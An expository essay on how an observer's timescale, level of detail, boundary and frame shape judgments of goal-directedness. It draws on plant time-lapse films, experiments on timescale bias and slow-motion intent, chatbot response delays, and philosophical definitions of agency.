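# How the Observer's Timescale and Level of Detail Affect Judgments of Goal-Directedness

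## What an observer must decide before saying that a process has a goal

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a process steers outcomes toward some state or result. A missile tracking an aircraft has a lot of it, a stone rolling downhill has little or none, and many cases, such as plants, firms, markets and software agents, lie in between. Judgments about these middle cases depend partly on the process and partly on the observer, who must choose how often to look, for how long, in how much detail, and what to count as part of the process.

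The timescale an observer chooses can change whether a plant's movement seems to have a goal. In *The Intelligent Plant*, a 2013 magazine article, Pollan recalls watching beans in his garden each spring and assuming that the shoots grew this way or that until they bumped into something to climb. Then Stefano Mancuso, a plant physiologist in Florence, showed him a time-lapse film of a young bean with a metal pole a couple of feet away, shot over two days at one frame every ten minutes. The shoot cast itself toward the pole again and again, and Pollan could find no word for this but "striving". At an ordinary 24 frames a second, the film's 288 frames last twelve seconds and show the movement about 14,400 times faster than it happened.

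Pollan took the film to Lincoln Taiz, an emeritus professor of plant physiology at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Taiz objected that a single film is an anecdote and that the bean was already leaning toward the pole in the first frame. Mancuso supplied another film, of two upright plants that behaved in much the same way, and Taiz granted that a consistent effect would be exciting. He would still class it as a tropism, a directional growth response like bending toward light, which in his view requires no intention. The change of speed may explain why Pollan saw striving where he had once seen aimless growth, but it cannot explain why Taiz disagreed, because he watched the same film.

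### Terms for what the observer chooses

Goal-directedness as defined above needs no mind. Even the float valve that stops a cistern from overfilling is goal-directed to some degree. *Agency* is the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and several definitions require more than that. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions from earlier philosophical work: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its action, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not, because the energy came from the ball and its operator.

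The *sampling interval* is the time between one recorded observation and the next, which is ten minutes in Mancuso's film. The *observation window* is the total time over which someone watches, which is two days in the film. Together they make up the *observer's timescale*. Playback speed is not part of it, because running the film faster or slower changes what a viewer sees but not the 288 recorded positions of the shoot.

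*Grain* is how finely a description distinguishes the parts and states of a process. The same bean can be described as one moving tip or as many thousands of growing cells. *Coarse-graining* replaces a detailed description with one that lumps states, parts or moments together, as when an observer notes only whether the tip is "near the pole" or "far from it". *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) describes this as mapping a vast number of fine states onto a much smaller set of classes, which the observer's resolution determines. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of AI agents, groups moments into episodes. An episode covers everything an agent does between taking up an intention and finishing or dropping it, and at a coarser scale the whole episode may count as a single behavior.

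*Agency in Physics* (2020) argues that agency points from past to future only because the large-scale world does, and that even stating this direction requires a distinction between large-scale and small-scale states. In a complete mechanical description, the direction would be a matter of convention. If that is right, coarse-graining is more than a loss of accuracy, because an observer who insists on the finest possible description loses one of agency's central features.

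An observer must also decide how specifically to describe the goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that runs toward cheese wants that piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a system directed toward a state that meets conditions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ from one directed toward a state that meets those conditions and one more. For the bean, the possible goals include reaching this pole, reaching any support, and getting its leaves into the light. A film that shows only one pole is consistent with all three. To tell them apart, the observer needs a different setup, such as one with a second support or a lamp on the far side.

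The *boundary* determines what counts as the system and what as its environment. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.

### The observer's timescale and the plant's

None of these choices changes how fast the plant moves. Raja, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *The dynamics of plant nutation*, filmed twenty bean plants from above at one frame a minute, from when the shoots began circling until a shoot touched a pole. Each film had 2,300 to 5,300 frames and covered about 38 to 88 hours. The researchers recorded one position every five frames and six positions per second of film, so each second of film holds 30 frames and covers 30 minutes of growth. The main frequency averaged 0.29 swings per second of film, so one swing took roughly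 100 minutes (30 ÷ 0.29). Across plants, the frequency ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, which corresponds to swings of about 200 down to 85 minutes.

Taking 100 minutes as the plant's cycle, four observers of the same bean would collect very different records:

| Observer | Sampling interval | Observation window | Records per swing | Swings in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener who watches closely for ten minutes | 1 second | 10 minutes | 6,000 | 0.1 |
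| Camera at one frame a minute | 1 minute | 38 to 88 hours | 100 | 23 to 53 |
| Camera at one frame every ten minutes | 10 minutes | 2 days | 10 | 29 |
| Gardener who looks once a day | 1 day | 14 days | 0.07 | about 200 |

The gardener who watches closely has the most detailed record but the least useful one, because it covers only a tenth of a swing. It shows the tip creeping in one direction, which fits both a shoot heading for the pole and a shoot passing through that point on its way around. Programs that infer goals from movement face the same difficulty. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which deals with simulated agents, notes that the early part of a path is compatible with several explanations. The gardener who visits daily sees only the slow drift of growth, because detecting a swing takes more than two records per cycle, which here means records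 less than 50 minutes apart. A camera set to exactly 100 minutes would catch the tip at the same point of its swing in every frame, so the shoot would not appear to circle even though it was constantly moving.

A plant has several timescales, so "the plant's timescale" is a simplification. In *Temporal Dynamics With and Without a Nervous System*, Bianchi, Guerra and colleagues (2025) put electrical signals in plants at fractions of a second to a few seconds, pressure changes in the cells at seconds to minutes, and hormonal signals at minutes to hours. A shoot that takes two days to reach a pole may depend on all of them. An observer who wants to watch a process at its own speed has to say which part of the process sets that speed.

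Mancuso told Pollan about a science-fiction story he remembered from his teens, in which aliens who live at a much higher speed arrive on Earth, detect no movement in humans, and take them for inert matter. The aliens' arrival does not change the humans' timescale, and few readers would conclude that the humans had no goals while the aliens were watching. That reaction is an intuition about what really has goals, and it is easy to confuse with a finding about how observers judge or how tests perform.

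### Three questions that need separate answers

The psychological question is whether people attribute goals differently when they see a process at different speeds and levels of detail. Pollan's change of mind suggests that they do, but he is only one viewer and conceded that time-lapse might have created an illusion. Experiments on movement speed and perceived mind test the question with many viewers. People also attribute goals to plants without seeing them on film. Gustav Fechner wrote in 1848, long before time-lapse, that climbing plants rotate their shoots to "seek out" something to grasp, as *G. T. Fechner (1848): Plants as sentient living beings* recounts.

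An observer can ask a methodological question, whether formal tests of goal-directedness give different results at different timescales and levels of detail, and a metaphysical one, whether a goal exists apart from any description of the process.

Answering yes to the psychological question does not settle the methodological one. Suppose every viewer sees striving in the fast film and none sees it in the slow one. A test computed from the 288 recorded positions would still return the same result for both, because it does not use playback speed. Conversely, keeping only one frame every 100 minutes removes the circling from the data and may well change a test's score, but it would not affect the judgments of viewers who saw only the original film.

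Shifting test results also do not show that there is no goal. The thinned record gives a different result because it has lost information about the shoot. Stable results, however, do not guarantee that a goal is meaningful. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20°C perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°". The fit would hold at any sampling interval and over any window, but hardly anyone would call that a meaningful goal.

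The literature is split on the metaphysical question. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, hold that an organism's norms arise from the internal processes that continually rebuild it, while a thermostat gets its function from a user or designer. They warn that if an observer may ascribe agency wherever some preferred state can be found, the concept can no longer distinguish organisms from thermostats. Powers (1978), in *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, similarly argued that a natural control system can organize itself only around the effects of its actions that reach its own inputs. Other effects cannot matter to it, even if an observer notices them.

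Rajcic and Søgaard take the opposing side, arguing that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a modeling framework fits a system. They also suggest that goals need not be intrinsic to agents. Their examples of measures that break down are good, but they concern how to measure goal-directedness, and the conclusion about intrinsic goals needs a further premise. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this when they write, about systems too complex to measure, that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence."

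Abel and colleagues maintain that any measurement of agency depends on a *frame*, the observer's prior choices of boundary, of variables, and of what counts as a goal and as adaptation. Showing that a frame is necessary does not settle the main question, which is whether goals are more like length or velocity. A table's length is a different number in feet and in meters, but the table has only one length, and a fixed rule converts between the numbers. Velocity also depends on a frame, but none of its values is the true one.

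Settling the metaphysical question would not settle the others either. If the bean does have a goal of its own, viewers and tests may still miss it. Attributing a goal to it can lead to good or bad predictions even if there is no such fact. In a passage that Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that whether something counts as an intentional system can be "settled pragmatically", without asking whether it really has beliefs.

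### Three families of definition, and an order of work

Cybernetic definitions, which go back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), treat behavior as purposeful when it is corrected by feedback. According to that paper, signals from the goal must guide the behavior at some point, restraining action that would otherwise overshoot.

Taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Definitions based on this stance count a system as goal-directed when treating it this way usefully predicts its behavior. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* gives the example of predicting a plant's behavior by assuming that it wants as much light as possible and believes it will get this by keeping its leaves flat toward the source.

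Behavioral definitions compute a score or test result from behavior that someone has observed or deliberately disturbed. In Matt MacDermott and colleagues' (2024) definition, as restated by Rajcic and Søgaard, a decision is goal-directed toward an outcome to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for that outcome" predicts the decision well.

Part of the dispute over the bean looks different once we separate these definitions. A tropism steered by signals from the pole could pass a cybernetic test, and Taiz could accept that result without conceding that the bean intends anything. If Pollan meant "striving" literally, he was claiming more than such a test can show.

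The choices also depend on one another, which suggests an order for making them. The observer starts by identifying initial impressions in order to discount them, because the apparent speed of a process can sway a judgment before any test has begun. The observer then chooses the boundary and the variables, because every test depends on them and an observer who picks them after seeing the results can often get the verdict they wanted. The observer next runs tests from more than one family where the data allow it, then repeats them at other sampling intervals, windows and grains and compares the verdicts. If a verdict changes, the record may have missed the relevant movement, as happens when the frames are further apart in time than the swings, or the process may steer toward different things at different scales. Telling these explanations apart usually takes an intervention, such as moving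 the pole while the shoot is still growing toward it.

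## How movement speed changes the minds people see

A moving thing can make a strong first impression even without a face, body or voice. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 of the students only to write down what happened, and 33 described living beings, usually people. The other student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. They told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as persons, and half of that group described two men fighting over a woman.

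Viewers tended to see whichever shape moved first as the cause. When a third group of 44 watched the film backwards, nearly all of them still described human actions, but the small triangle now seemed to hit the large one rather than being hit by it. Parovel (2023), in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, reviews decades of later work and concludes that such impressions are fast, automatic and irresistible. If so, an observer cannot avoid them by trying to be neutral and needs some way to correct for them afterwards.

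### Four studies of timescale bias

In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) varied the speed of movement, which Heider and Simmel had not done in their film. They were following Daniel Dennett's suggestion that people are most likely to see minds in things that move at human speed, a tendency they call *timescale bias*.

Their first study surveyed 240 people in three samples about 22 familiar things, including humans, dogs, hummingbirds, sloths, vines and rocks. Participants marked one line to show how fast each thing moves and another to show how clearly it appears to have a mind. They tended to see less mind in a thing the further they rated its speed from that of humans, whether faster or slower. The average correlations between this difference in speed and the mind ratings were -.50, -.44 and -.63 in the three samples. On the 115-millimeter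 lines, humans averaged 68 for speed and 108 for mind, Venus flytraps 40 and 32, and sunflowers 23 and 11.

Rocks and plants may inflate these correlations, since few people would attribute a mind to a rock at any speed. Among animals alone, a curve that peaked at intermediate speeds explained 37 percent of the variation in mind ratings, while a straight line explained 6 percent and was not statistically significant. Brain weight did not predict the ratings, but people may think dogs are smarter than sloths for other reasons unrelated to speed.

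The second study used unfamiliar targets to get around this problem. Sixty-three students each watched nine films of robots, animated shapes and stop-motion action figures, three at each of three speeds. The medium speed approximated the rhythm of human walking, 40 to 65 strides a minute. Slow versions ran at 7 to 45 percent of the medium speed, and fast versions ran at 2.5 to 8 times the medium speed. Students rated how conscious, intelligent and thoughtful each target seemed and how intentional its behavior looked. Ratings peaked at medium speed and were lowest at fast speed. But the fast films lasted only 3 seconds on average, compared with 26 for the medium ones and 88 for the slow ones, so viewers had much less information on which to base their ratings.

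In the third study, 49 students watched real people walking along a city street. Each student first rated one person walking at 0.67, 1.35 or 2.03 meters a second, and then two others at the remaining speeds. The person walking at average speed scored highest on a combined rating of competence, intelligence, smartness and having a mind. This held when the researchers counted only the first walker each student saw, so it did not depend on comparing the three. In that analysis, speed explained 18 percent of the variation in ratings. When all three ratings were counted, the slowest walkers scored lowest, whereas in the second study the fastest targets had. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the slowest and fastest speeds in each study were not equally far from human speed. That is plausible, but exactly how ratings change with speed remains uncertain.

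### A blob that moved the same way every time

The fourth study matters most because its target, a purple blob, moved identically in all conditions. Ninety-four students watched a 35-second animation in which the blob oozed down a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. Behind it, animated people jogged, smoked and walked a dog. Depending on the version, they moved at the blob's pace, a third of that pace or 3.3 times that pace. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when the people moved at its pace.

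In the earlier studies, viewers may have been responding to the target's own behavior, such as a robot moving so slowly that it seemed faulty. But any score computed from the blob's path alone would be the same in all three films, so the difference in judgments must come from the background and how viewers used it. Similarly, Szego and Rutherford (2007), in *Actual and illusory differences in constant speed influence the perception of animacy*, found that illusory differences in speed affected a simpler judgment, whether an object looks alive, much as real ones did.

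The fourth study also has the weakest result. Its eta squared, the share of variation in ratings that the effect explains, was .04, compared with .13 in the second study and .30 in the full comparison of walkers. The test statistic, *F*(1, 91) = 3.85, corresponds to a p-value of about .053, just above the conventional .05 threshold. In the pretest, 32 other people rated the speed of the background figures on a 7-point scale, and the averages were 2.70 for the slow version, 3.91 for the matching one and 4.10 for the fast one. The last two barely differ, so it is unclear why the blob would have seemed slow beside the fast figures. The effect may be real, but it needs a larger replication.

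### Prediction, imitation or liking

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people see minds where doing so is useful. Working out what something wants is of little use if it moves too fast to catch or avoid, or so slowly that anyone can get around it. They add that people can learn by imitating things that move at speeds people can match, and that a general habit of using oneself as the standard may strengthen the bias toward seeing minds in things that move at human speed.

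The blob is a problem for the first two explanations because a viewer could have predicted, escaped or copied it equally well in all three films. Morewedge and colleagues use this point to reject a rival theory, that a human tempo makes an action easier to process, but it also counts against their own. They could reply that people have acquired a rule of thumb based on the pace of nearby humans and apply it even when it is useless. That would fit the result, but then the experiment does not test whether people acquired the rule because it was useful.

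In *Attributing Mind to Others*, an honors thesis at Union College (New York), Zhuzha (2011) tested whether people use themselves as the standard when judging other minds. If people project their own minds onto those who move as they do, fast walkers should see more mind in other fast walkers. Zhuzha secretly timed participants as they walked down a hall to drop a questionnaire in a box. How closely a participant's pace matched that of a person on film did not predict how much mind the participant attributed to that person. Participants did attribute more mind to people they liked.

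Liking is at the center of the most serious challenge to timescale bias. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, whose second author had also worked on the original studies, noticed that the earlier ratings of walkers used only favorable traits, such as "smart" and "competent". A person who simply makes a good impression would score well on all of them. This is a *halo effect*, in which general favor toward someone spills over into judgments of specific traits. To separate favor from mind, they showed films from the original research and added unfavorable traits that also require a mind, such as "deceptive" and "scheming". If average-speed walkers seem to have more mind, they should score higher on these too. They scored lower:

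| Study | Traits | Slow | Average | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 51 people | Favorable | 4.22 | 4.89 | 4.68 |
| Pilot, 51 people | Unfavorable | 4.67 | 4.34 | 4.69 |
| Main study, 96 people | Favorable | 4.24 | 4.59 | 4.12 |
| Main study, 96 people | Unfavorable | 4.21 | 3.92 | 4.46 |

All ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 7. In the pilot, the rating for "conscious", perhaps the trait closest to simply having a mind, hardly changed (5.16, 5.24 and 5.22). In the main study, which used equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable traits, speed had no overall effect.

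For human walkers, the halo explanation fits better than a general increase in perceived mind, but it is incomplete. How positively viewers felt about a walker accounted for 63 percent of the link between unusual speed and unfavorable traits, and only 22 percent of the link with favorable ones. Hernandez and colleagues also showed viewers only people, and they leave open whether the explanation extends to animals, robots and animations. Viewers may well feel warmer toward a person walking normally, but it is less obvious why they would feel warmer toward a blob eating a car because the joggers behind it had slowed down or sped up.

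### Later tests and slow motion

Zhuzha also failed to find the basic effect. Average mind ratings were 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 at speeds of 3.92, 4.66 and 5.72 kilometers an hour, respectively, although participants could generally tell the speeds apart. These speeds were all within the normal walking range of roughly 2.5 to 6 kilometers an hour, while the people in the original films walked outside it, at about 2.4 when slow and 7.3 when fast.

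The analysis covered 64 people, enough for about a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the 18 percent in the original street study, but a narrower range of speeds would probably produce a smaller effect. The films also showed an empty street, and if the blob study is right, viewers judge a person's speed by comparison with other pedestrians. The thesis is therefore good evidence against a large bias within ordinary walking speeds, but it provides little evidence about extreme speeds.

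Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020) partially tested this with animated stick figures in *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*. They raised the frame rate from about 10 to 23 frames a second and asked viewers to describe what they saw. Viewers described the faster figures in less intentional terms when the figures moved at random or did something simple together, such as chasing or dancing. Speed made no such difference when one figure seemed to be tricking or seducing the other, so the pattern of movement can apparently matter more than its speed. The experiment had no slow condition, so it cannot show whether ratings peak at the speed of human movement.

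Actions look more intentional when people watch them in slow motion. Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016) found this in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, which reports four experiments in which 1,610 people watched surveillance footage of a murder or replays of violent contact in professional football. The effect arose partly because slow motion made viewers feel that the person had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, reminding viewers of the actual elapsed time weakened the effect but did not remove it.

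This does not necessarily contradict timescale bias. Viewers of a shooting already assume that the gunman has a mind and are judging whether he meant to shoot. The extra seconds on screen make it seem that he had more time to think. When a robot takes a minute to cross a room, viewers are instead judging whether it has a mind at all.

Results for referees are mixed. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that slow motion led referees to give more severe cards. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced* reports that elite officials' judgments of intent did not differ significantly with video speed. Since both studies tested officials, refereeing experience alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The first study measured punishments and the second measured judgments of intent, and a referee might punish a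 tackle more heavily because it looks more dangerous in slow motion.

### Response speed in chatbots

A chatbot's response time can also affect how thoughtful its answers seem. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people complete writing or advice tasks with a chatbot whose answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The software requested each answer immediately and held the text back until the delay was over, so a longer wait did not mean more computation. Participants rated the answers as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 interpreted it as the AI thinking or processing. The effect on thoughtfulness ratings was about as small as the one in the blob study (eta squared = .037), and trust did not change.

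Response time also seems to affect how people see chatbots. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) commonly read a chatbot's thinking time as effort, and some users of an emotionally supportive version felt that it was pausing to think about them. *Beyond Words* (2025) describes earlier studies in which people found delayed replies more humanlike than near-instant ones.

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants preferred the virtual characters that answered after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked the ones that took 6.5 seconds. Together with Tan and colleagues' result, this suggests that a slower machine can seem more thoughtful but be less pleasant to use. A halo effect would push both judgments in the same direction, so it may explain judgments of machines less well than judgments of pedestrians.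 The comparison is loose because Tan and colleagues used typed tasks, while the other study used conversations with animated characters.

It is also unclear what human speed would mean for a chatbot. A person can return a greeting in under a second but might need ten minutes to draft an advertising slogan. A chatbot that took nine seconds for either task would be slower than a person at the greeting and much faster at the slogan.

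### Replaying the record

None of these experiments directly measured whether people saw a goal. Morewedge and colleagues asked about mind, intelligence, competence, consciousness, thought and intention. Tan and colleagues asked whether answers were thoughtful, which is partly a judgment of quality. Goal-directedness requires none of these things. Intention comes closest, but a viewer could recognize that the blob was heading for the car in every film and still change their mind about whether it meant to eat the car. Likewise, a pedestrian seen as scheming is pursuing a goal at least as much as one seen as helpful.

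The scale that Morales-Bader and colleagues used separates judgments of purpose from judgments of mental states. A description scores 0 if nothing in it is deliberate, 1 to 3 if a figure acts with a purpose, alone or with another figure, and 4 or 5 if the figure has mental states or responds to those of others. An observer can make the same distinction by recording separately what result the process seems to be steering toward and how much it seems to think.

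The observer can then replay the record at several speeds and see whether either answer changes. For Mancuso's bean film, human walking can help set the speeds. If his bean took about 100 minutes per swing, like those that Raja and colleagues filmed, its swings would match the 40 to 65 strides a minute of human walking at 4,000 to 6,500 times life speed. The film ran at about 14,400 times, so the shoot swings two to four times as often as a person strides. Useful comparisons would be 5,000 times, which plays the two days in 35 seconds, and 1,000 times, which takes almost three minutes. Every version should contain all 288 frames, and the observer should crop out people, clocks and anything else that reveals a normal pace. The slower versions will look jerky, which may also affect judgments.

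Showing each speed to different people is better than showing every speed to the same person. WTTW News' *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds* describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that slow motion could not have biased the jurors, because they had seen the footage at both speeds. MindBlog's *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016) reproduces the researchers' summary of four further experiments, with 2,737 people, in which seeing both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

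If a judgment changes when only the playback speed changes, it is a response to how the film is presented. If viewers at every speed agree that the bean is heading for the pole, but only those who see the fast film say that it knows where the pole is, the observer can treat the pole as a possible goal to test and set aside the claim about knowledge.

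## Choosing the boundary and the variables

Before testing whether the pole is the bean's goal, an observer has to decide what counts as the bean and which of its changes to record. Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that such decisions can determine whether there is any goal-directed behavior to find.

### Entropy with and without the demon

A goal-directed system can reach the same end from many starting points, as when a self-driving car reaches the same parking area from anywhere in the city. Samengo describes this as a fall in *entropy*, which measures how many states a system could be in. With *n* equally likely states, the entropy is log₂ *n* bits, so it falls when many possible starting states lead to a few final ones. She also argues that whenever a system's entropy falls, an observer can treat the few final states as its goal. Observing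 a single trip is not enough to show that entropy falls, because the car might not have arrived from another street or in heavier traffic.

Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, a creature from a thought experiment in physics. A gas fills two chambers, and the demon works a sliding door between them so that molecules can pass from right to left but not back. Suppose there are 100 molecules and the observer records only which side each one is on. At first each molecule is equally likely to be on either side, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or 100 bits. At the end every molecule is on the left, which is a single arrangement, or 0 bits, so the gas behaves as though its goal were to shrink.

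To do this, the demon has to register which side each molecule comes from. Its memory is blank at first and gains one bit per molecule:

| Molecules dealt with | Entropy of the gas | Entropy of the demon's memory | Gas and memory together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 bits | 0 bits | 100 bits |
| 50 | 50 bits | 50 bits | 100 bits |
| 100 | 0 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |

An observer who counts only the gas as the system sees entropy fall and can ascribe a goal, but one who also includes the demon's memory sees no fall, because the information about where the molecules started has only moved there. If the demon erases that information, it uses energy and passes the disorder on to something else. Samengo points out that animals get rid of disorder by taking in orderly molecules such as glucose and giving off carbon dioxide, water and heat.

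The choice of variables matters as much as the boundary. If the observer counts how many molecules are on the left without tracking which ones, the entropy of the gas falls to 0 from about 4.4 bits instead of 100. If the observer records only the total number of molecules in the two chambers, the entropy is 0 throughout and shows no decrease. Samengo notes that the total entropy would also be zero at all times if someone could specify the state of every particle in the universe, so nothing in that complete description would count as goal-directed.

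Samengo's accounting is sound, but falling entropy is a poor test for goals. Cups of coffee that start at many different temperatures all end at room temperature, and few people would say that coffee aims to cool. Samengo accepts this consequence, writing that any local fall in entropy, however trivial, seems enough for an observer to ascribe agency. The test also misses some goals. A person who shuffles a new deck of cards turns one known order into one of a vast number, so entropy rises even though the person did what they meant to do. The demon is an even more awkward case, because the gas it sorts passes the test but the demon itself fails, since entropy rises from 0 to 100 bits with the boundary around the demon alone.

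### Boundaries that a system makes for itself

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, deny that a gas in a container is an agent, because the container holds it together from outside. They set three conditions. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings (*individuality*), it must be the active source of what it does (*interactional asymmetry*), and it must regulate its activity by norms that it generates itself (*normativity*). Abel and colleagues arrive at four by splitting normativity into having a goal and adapting to pursue it. Barandiaran and colleagues apply their conditions to five cases:

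| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Barandiaran and colleagues defend the individuality condition with a regress argument. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every boundary came from an observer, the observer would be an individual only because of another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because its chemical reactions produce the membrane that contains them, and the reactions would run down without one another's support. They generalize this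 into the rule that a boundary should include every process that depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other.

The regress shows at most that some individuals do not need an observer. Other agents may still need one, so engineers could still draw the boundary of a robot. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) likewise separates the question of what starts an action from the question of whether the system sets its own boundary. Samengo answers the regress by saying that a brain builds its own self the same way it ascribes purposes to others, though she does not claim to know how the self and its observer are related.

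The second condition, being the active source, is harder to pin down than it looks. If it meant supplying the energy, a gliding bird would not be acting, since the wind carries it. If it meant having the greater statistical influence on events, a person diving off a cliff would hardly differ from a person falling off it, because gravity and air dominate both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

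d*S*/d*t* = *F*_Q(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*_Q(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*_T(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how each changes the other. The agent and environment are symmetrical until the third line, where the agent changes some of the conditions, *p*, during a limited interval *T*. By tensing certain muscles, the diver changes the conditions from standing on rock to falling freely.

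The interval *T* limits which records can reveal an action. A fall of ten meters lasts about 1.4 seconds, so a camera taking one frame a second would catch the diver in the air once or twice and could easily miss the push-off. A faster camera would also miss the push-off if it started recording afterward.

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that agency takes up time and space, and that a snapshot of an agent shows only "a dead organization". They describe an action as starting when the system senses a harmful trend, then building up, reversing the trend, and winding down. An observer using a window shorter than this sequence sees only a fragment, which may look aimless. Short actions are also parts of longer processes, such as tasks, learning and development, so there may be no single window that suits an agent.

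The bacterium *E. coli* swims toward higher concentrations of food. An observer sees it move through space, but the bacterium detects only whether the concentration is rising or falling over time, not its own position. An observer who records only position can describe where the bacterium goes but misses the change in concentration that guides it.

This definition is meant to take the decision away from the observer, but it only partly succeeds. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that a modeler often has to choose what counts as changing the conditions of an interaction and what is merely part of it. The definition does still separate agents from cooling coffee. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, makes the contrast explicit by tying agency to self-sustaining systems far from equilibrium, in which goals take the place of equilibria. Coffee cools until it reaches equilibrium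 with the room, whereas a cell must stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings to remain alive.

### The four choices in a frame

The prior choices that Abel and colleagues call a frame might look like this for a thermostat:

| Condition | Prior choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where the boundary lies | Sensor and switch | Sensor, switch and heater |
| Source of action | Which causes to include | Sensor reading and switch | Sensor reading, switch and the person who sets the dial |
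| Normativity | What counts as a meaningful goal | Any goal that fits the behavior | Only a goal that improves predictions |
| Adaptivity | Which changes count as adapting | Any change in output | Only a change in the rule that produces the output |

Nan Jiang's work on programs that learn by trial and error using a neural network shows how individuality depends on where the boundary is drawn. The boundary of the learner could enclose the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. That choice can change the results when researchers assess the program, including which strategy is best for it.

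Drawing a boundary does not settle which side is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that turns a history of signals into actions, and an environment as a rule that turns such a history into observations. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. For example, a thermostat turns temperatures into heating commands, and the room turns heat into temperatures. Distinguishing the two requires a criterion beyond the exchange of signals, such as Barandiaran and colleagues' asymmetry.

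The source of an action depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Abel and colleagues take this point from Zachary Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agents. If a model of a heated room leaves out the person who set the dial, the thermostat appears to originate the heating. When the model includes that person, the thermostat may look like a link between their decision and the heater.

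The argument about goals draws on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring from behavior what reward a system is seeking. Suppose a thermostat sets the heating to on or off once a minute for an hour. There are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, more than a billion billion. If the supposed reward is zero whatever happens, every sequence earns the same total, so every sequence is optimal and the reward function rules out none of them. Choosing a more informative reward requires some further principle, such as preferring simple explanations.

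The broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° shows that a specific goal can fit a device's behavior without explaining it. Its behavior matches "set the temperature to 20°" perfectly, but its output would be the same in any weather and at any dial setting. An observer could detect this by cooling the room or turning the dial, since a working thermostat would respond. The stated goal is the same for both devices, so the adaptivity condition is needed to tell them apart.

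But the observer must also choose what counts as adapting. A thermostat that switches on below 20° and off above it changes its output as the room cools, but it follows the same rule all winter. It therefore adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change of rule does. Abel and colleagues credit the general point to Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

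### Why relative does not mean arbitrary

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and an exact definition of a frame to future work. A proof would have to separate two claims that are easy to confuse: that measuring agency requires a frame, and that changing the frame changes the verdict. The four choices support the first claim well. The evidence for the second is narrower, because the examples about causal variables and adaptivity show only that some or many systems get different verdicts under different frames. A bird might be an agent, and a rock a non-agent, under every frame anyone has reason to use.

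They also call the choice of frame "arbitrary", but needing to choose a frame doesn't make the choice arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 1 meter a second in a train moving at 30 is moving at 31 meters a second for an observer on the platform and at 1 for an observer on board. Each observer's frame determines the figure, and either observer can convert the other's figure by adding or subtracting 30. Both agree that the passenger is moving at 1 meter a second relative to the seats.

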